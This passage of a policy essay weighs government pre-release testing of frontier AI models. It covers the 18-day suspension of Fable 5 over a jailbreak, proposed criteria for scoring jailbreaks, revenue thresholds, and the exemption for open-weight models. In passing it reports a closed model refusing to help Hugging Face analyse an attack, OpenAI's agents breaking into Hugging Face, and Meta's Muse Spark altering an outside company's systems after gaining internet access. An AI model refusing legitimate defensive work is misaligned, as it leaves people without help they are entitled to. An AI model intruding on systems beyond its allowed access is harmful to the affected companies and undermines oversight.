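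Mythos 5's partners also lost access for two weeks, so they couldn't use it to find flaws in their own software. This probably mattered little for open-source projects, which already had thousands of known flaws still to fix. The loss was greater for companies with enough engineers to fix flaws as fast as the model found them. Some of the loss continues, because the new filter blocks more harmless coding requests than the old one did.

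The damage to confidence may last longer. Reuters' *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) reports that Anthropic listed the June order among the risks in its share offering prospectus and warned investors that something similar could happen again. OpenAI restricted GPT-5.6 at the government's request, though it had received no such order.

Not all of this should be counted as the cost of testing before release. Fable 5 had been through extensive tests, with the government taking part, but there was no agreement on how bad a jailbreak must be before the government acts, or on how long the developer has to fix it. The journalist Shakeel Hashim, quoted in Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* (2026), made the same complaint, that the order rested on no formal testing process or agreed thresholds.

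Anthropic has since proposed scoring each jailbreak on four points:

- how far it takes the user beyond what existing tools can do;
- how many different harmful tasks it works for;
- how little effort it takes to turn it into an attack;
- how easily other people could find it.

Anthropic's evidence suggests that Amazon's jailbreak would score very low on the first point and low on the second. Under a settled procedure, officials might have let Fable 5 stay on sale while Anthropic trained the new filter, which took less than three weeks. They could still have acted within hours if criminals had already been using a universal jailbreak.

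However, a settled procedure may not be quicker. The FRONTIER Act would allow a provisional suspension of up to 45 days, two and a half times as long as the June suspension. The Act's advantage is that officials would have to defend the suspension in court. The June order had a much weaker legal basis. The Harvard Law Review's blog points out that it required a licence for the models themselves. At most, users had potential access to controlled information that a model had not yet written, and the export-control office has said that potential access doesn't count as a release.

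Anthropic's draft bill would set a still tighter procedure. The Commerce Department could stop a model only by persuading a federal judge in Washington, and only over a near-term risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Anthropic has just had a model suspended and has an obvious interest in making the next suspension difficult, but its bill would also subject every large developer to outside evaluation.

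### Sparing small firms

A $2 million test is trivial for a company with $500 million in yearly revenue (0.4%), but it would take 40% of the revenue of a start-up that brings in $5 million. Bills on frontier AI therefore usually apply only to companies above a certain size. Common thresholds are $100 million in computing costs and $500 million in yearly revenue, and it matters a lot whether a company must exceed one or both to be covered.

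Americans for Responsible Innovation would cover a developer that meets either a training-cost threshold or a revenue threshold. The AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the Homeland Security Department shut down dangerous systems, requires both. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), training must cost over $100 million and the operator must have earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous year. Only the first rule would cover a start-up that spends $150 million on its first model and has no sales yet. Read literally, the second would also miss a new system from a giant company, because the system would have earned nothing the year before. A revenue test of this kind might work for a shutdown power, but it makes no sense for a test before release.

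Thresholds mostly resolve the concern that testing entrenches the largest companies. Wilson argues that the cost of training already keeps small firms out of the frontier, and her figures support this, because a firm that couldn't pay for the tests couldn't have paid for the computing either. But a threshold doesn't protect small firms that build products on someone else's model, and those firms lost access to Fable 5 along with everyone else.

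### Should open-weight models be exempt?

The federal testing scheme leaves out open-weight models, although AISI estimates that the best of them are only four to seven months behind closed models at hacking.

*Trump’s AI exemption isn’t an oversight gap. It’s a national security masterstroke* (Washington Examiner, 2026) defends the exemption. It argues that a closed model stays under its developer's control, so the model tested is the one customers will use. People retrain and compress open-weight models and connect them to tools after release, so a test of the original may be obsolete within days and still falsely reassure users. Burak Oktenli, who wrote the article, would rather test the systems people actually run, with their passwords and network access. He also fears that mandatory tests would slow American open models to China's benefit.

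Open models can give defenders help that closed models may refuse. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face asked a closed American model to help analyse the attack. The model refused because its filters classified the request as hacking. Hugging Face then used GLM 5.2, an open-weight Chinese model, on its own computers, according to Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models*.

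MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, argues against exempting open-weight models from the review. During a hacking test, a contractor's mistake gave Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 access to the internet, and it altered an outside company's systems. Meta plans to publish the weights of the next version, and MacCarthy says it would be strange if doing so exempted that version from the checks the older one faced. He also thinks the government could partly enforce a ban on a dangerous open model, because most people get such models from Hugging Face or run them on servers owned by Amazon, Google or Microsoft, which are all subject to American law.

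MacCarthy is right about the exemption but too optimistic about enforcement. He compares a ban on dangerous models to a ban on guns, but model weights, unlike guns, can be copied, and spies and organised criminals need only one copy. A ban would mainly keep the model away from careless companies and casual criminals.

Oktenli's argument about obsolete tests is strong against tests of filters, which anyone can strip out of an open model, but much weaker against tests of dangerous abilities. If an open model can already take over a protected network without filters, retraining by its users is unlikely to make it safer and may make it more dangerous. A test before release therefore gives a minimum estimate of the danger while it is still possible to withhold the weights. This makes the test more valuable for an open model than for a closed one, which its developer can fix after release, as Anthropic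 did.

Foreign developers are a harder problem. Just Security's article proposes making passing the tests a condition of selling any model in the United States, open or closed, and notes that China already imposes a similar condition on foreign models. American officials have examined the Chinese model Kimi K3, which shows that they can test a model without its developer's help once the weights are public, though by then they can only issue a warning.

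Testing closed models alone helps only until an open model acquires the same dangerous skills. Suppose a closed model has a skill that criminals would use at a steady rate for a year. If an open model acquires it after four months, strict filters on the closed model can prevent at most a third of that year's misuse, or at most 58% if it takes seven months. Each new closed model starts another such period, so filters could keep criminals permanently four to seven months behind defenders. That delay is useful against hacking but would do little against a pathogen, so the exemption for open models is hardest to justify in biology.

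### Secret tests

The White House discussed its cyber tests with OpenAI and Anthropic but does not plan to publish the details. Semafor concludes that this secrecy won't give people confidence in the results, since governments don't approve medicines or cars by secret methods. But it also sees a reason for the secrecy, because early access gives the government a head start on new methods of attack and defence, which it would want to keep private in any case.

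Secrecy also prevents developers from training a model to pass the tests, but it means nobody outside can catch the testers' mistakes. AISI published the setup error in its Zero Energy range, so readers can judge how much it matters. If the NSA made a similar error, a developer might be delayed by a month and never find out why. Secrecy can also hide how thin the tests are, and Semafor suspects that they are still thin.

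Officials could keep the tasks secret and still publish the threshold, each model's overall result, and how often the test flags models that later prove harmless. They could also release old tasks once every model can do them, and none of this would help an attacker much.

### The price of missing something

These costs must be weighed against the harm that testing prevents, as in the earlier value formula. Suppose that each year the government spends $100 million on testing and developers spend $5 million on each of ten models, for a total of $150 million. The NotPetya malware did about $10 billion of damage, so the tests would pay for themselves if they prevented one attack of that size every 67 years.

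Suppose each of the ten models also reaches the public ten days late, and each day of delay costs users and developers $10 million. That adds $1 billion a year, so the tests would have to prevent such an attack about every nine years. These figures for delay are invented, but they show why a government that wants cheap testing should worry less about CAISI's budget than about starting reviews early and finishing them on time. If anything, a bigger budget would save money by making the reviews faster.

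A missed hazard in biology could be far worse than NotPetya, which might justify a longer delay. Nobody has measured how much more a broad audit would catch, so it has no comparable break-even figure.

There is even less evidence about innovation. Critics say mandatory tests would slow American companies down, while supporters such as Wilson say tests would increase trust, which would lead more businesses to use AI. Wilson relies on surveys of what people say they trust, and the critics mostly rely on comparisons with other industries. Neither side has shown how a month's delay in releasing a frontier model affects new products or investment.

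The 18-day suspension of Fable 5 would be a good case for studying what users lose when a model is unavailable. Millions of people lost access on the same evening and regained it on a known date, while users of OpenAI's and Google's models kept theirs. Researchers could compare how much software the two groups wrote, or how many flaws they repaired, during the suspension.
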